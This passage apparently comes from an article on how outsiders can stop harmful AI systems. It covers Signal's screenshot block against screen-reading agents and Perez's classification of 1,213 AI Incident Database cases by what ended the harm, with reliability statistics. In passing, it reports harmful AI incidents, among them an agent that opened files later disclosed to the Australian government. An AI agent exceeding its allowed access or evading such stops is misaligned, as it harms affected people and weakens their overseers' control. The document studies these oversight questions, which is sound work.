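Someone who sends a private message cannot stop the recipient from letting an AI agent read it along with everything else on her screen. As an outsider, the sender usually cannot tell that the agent is there. He can ask the recipient to switch it off, but she decides whether to do so.

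In November 2026 the messaging service Signal introduced a block on screenshots. Some agents read a device's screen by taking screenshots, as Comet's assistant does in a browser, and such a block should keep them from seeing the conversation. Signal took a similar step on Windows in 2025 in response to Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly captures the screen.

The block protects even a sender who has never heard of AI agents, and it works without the agent developer's agreement. But Signal controls it, so the sender cannot extend it to another app and would lose its protection if Signal withdrew it. The block also cannot stop a recipient who wants the agent to have the message, since she can photograph her screen with a second phone or type out the words.

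Signal's restriction on screen capture also deprives recipients of an easy way to keep an address or preserve a threatening message for the police. Signal has to restrict every kind of screen capture because the app cannot readily tell whether a person or an agent is taking the screenshot. If operating systems required agents to identify themselves to other apps, Signal could block agents and still let people take screenshots.

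### What ended the harm in 1,213 incidents

A few well-documented cases cannot show how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, so Perez turned to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used the records as of May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. He developed his classification rules on 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the remaining 1,400. He dropped 187 of these because AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

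In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in one of five ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| Order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| Court order | 41 | 17% |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Technical stop inside the system | 32 | 13% |

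Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm or the system's continued use, so he excluded withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. The 80 per cent therefore includes both accidents that were over in seconds, such as a fatal car crash, and systems that went on making bad decisions for years. An outsider has a realistic chance to object only to the long-running systems, so the figure does not show that outsiders tried to stop all these systems and failed.

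Institutions carried out most of the stops. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. The people affected could not have switched off any of these systems, but public complaints and lawsuits can push an institution to act.

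The data cannot show how often that happened. Perez's coding scheme recorded who triggered each stop, but he did not calculate how well the two models agreed on these entries, so their reliability is unknown. The 76 private decisions may include both companies that withdrew a product after a newspaper story and companies that withdrew one after their own tests.

Court orders are the only category in which outsiders often have a formal role. Of the 41 orders, 28 were based on public law, such as constitutional or administrative rules, and 13 on private claims. Even a successful claim may come too late to stop the system. Deanna Amato challenged a debt that the Australian government's automated "robodebt" system had wrongly assigned to her, and a court set it aside in 2019, but the government had already stopped raising debts by that method.

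### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped the system in the 972 cases where nobody did. In 340 of them, a way to stop it was available. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but somebody would first have had to create the technology or the legal power to do so.

A stop counted as available if anyone could have activated it, including the system's owner. For many of the 340 unused stops, the only person with access may have been the one who wanted the system to keep running, so the total doesn't show how many stops bystanders could have used.

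In 506 of the 632 cases (80 per cent), the technology existed but legal or institutional authority was missing. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of suspending it, and defendants had no right to force anyone to do so. Researchers documented its errors and defendants challenged it, but the courts that heard the challenges let it continue.

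This result does not apply to AI agents. Only 35 of the 632 cases involved systems that Perez classed as agentic, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical. Of these 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, six involved software agents and one involved another kind of system. A new legal right to stop an agent would have achieved little in these cases unless somebody had also built a way to do so.

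The six software agents are too few to support a general conclusion, but the cases above suggest that an outsider may need both elements. Services Australia needed information that only OpenAI had, while Shambaugh needed an owner he could identify and perhaps a law that required the owner to act.

Harmful agentic systems were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for systems with no agentic features. Perez cannot say why, but regulators may watch autonomous systems more closely, or those systems may cause more alarming harm. The comparison also depends on the two models' judgements about autonomy, which matched less often than their judgements about what had stopped the system.

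The number of cases put down to missing legal powers depends partly on how Perez classified deepfakes and other fabricated media. He counted these cases as legal gaps because victims had no effective right to have the material removed, including across borders. He also noted that no technology could reliably screen it out before publication. A reader who gave more weight to that problem would move many of the 506 cases into the technical group.

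A legislature can give outsiders authority they lack. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the United States enacted in May 2025, a person depicted in an intimate image published without consent can ask a platform to remove it without first getting a court order. Once the platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request does not stop the program that made the image, and many people may see the image during those 48 hours.

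### How reliable the incident data are

The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the incidents, and about whether a stop was feasible in about 60 per cent. The first figure sounds high, but two coders would often agree by chance when most incidents have the same answer. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

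Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63 per cent of cases. For feasibility the kappa was only 0.32. Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, but these scores still leave a lot of room for error.

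Perez resolved disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance, and personally decided those that involved agentic systems or physical harm. The finding that most incidents had no stop doesn't depend on how he resolved them. The share was 80 per cent, and would have been about 86 per cent if he had resolved the contested cases the other way. The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain, because he has no agreement score for it.

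Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, choosing mostly difficult or serious ones, and changed the coding in five. The error rate among easier cases is probably lower, but his sample cannot establish it.

The database contains only incidents that somebody reported publicly. Like the robotaxi records, it probably understates how often outsiders succeed. It also omits harm that nobody has discovered. Until OpenAI told the Australian government about the files its agent had opened, that incident could not have appeared in any public record of AI failures.
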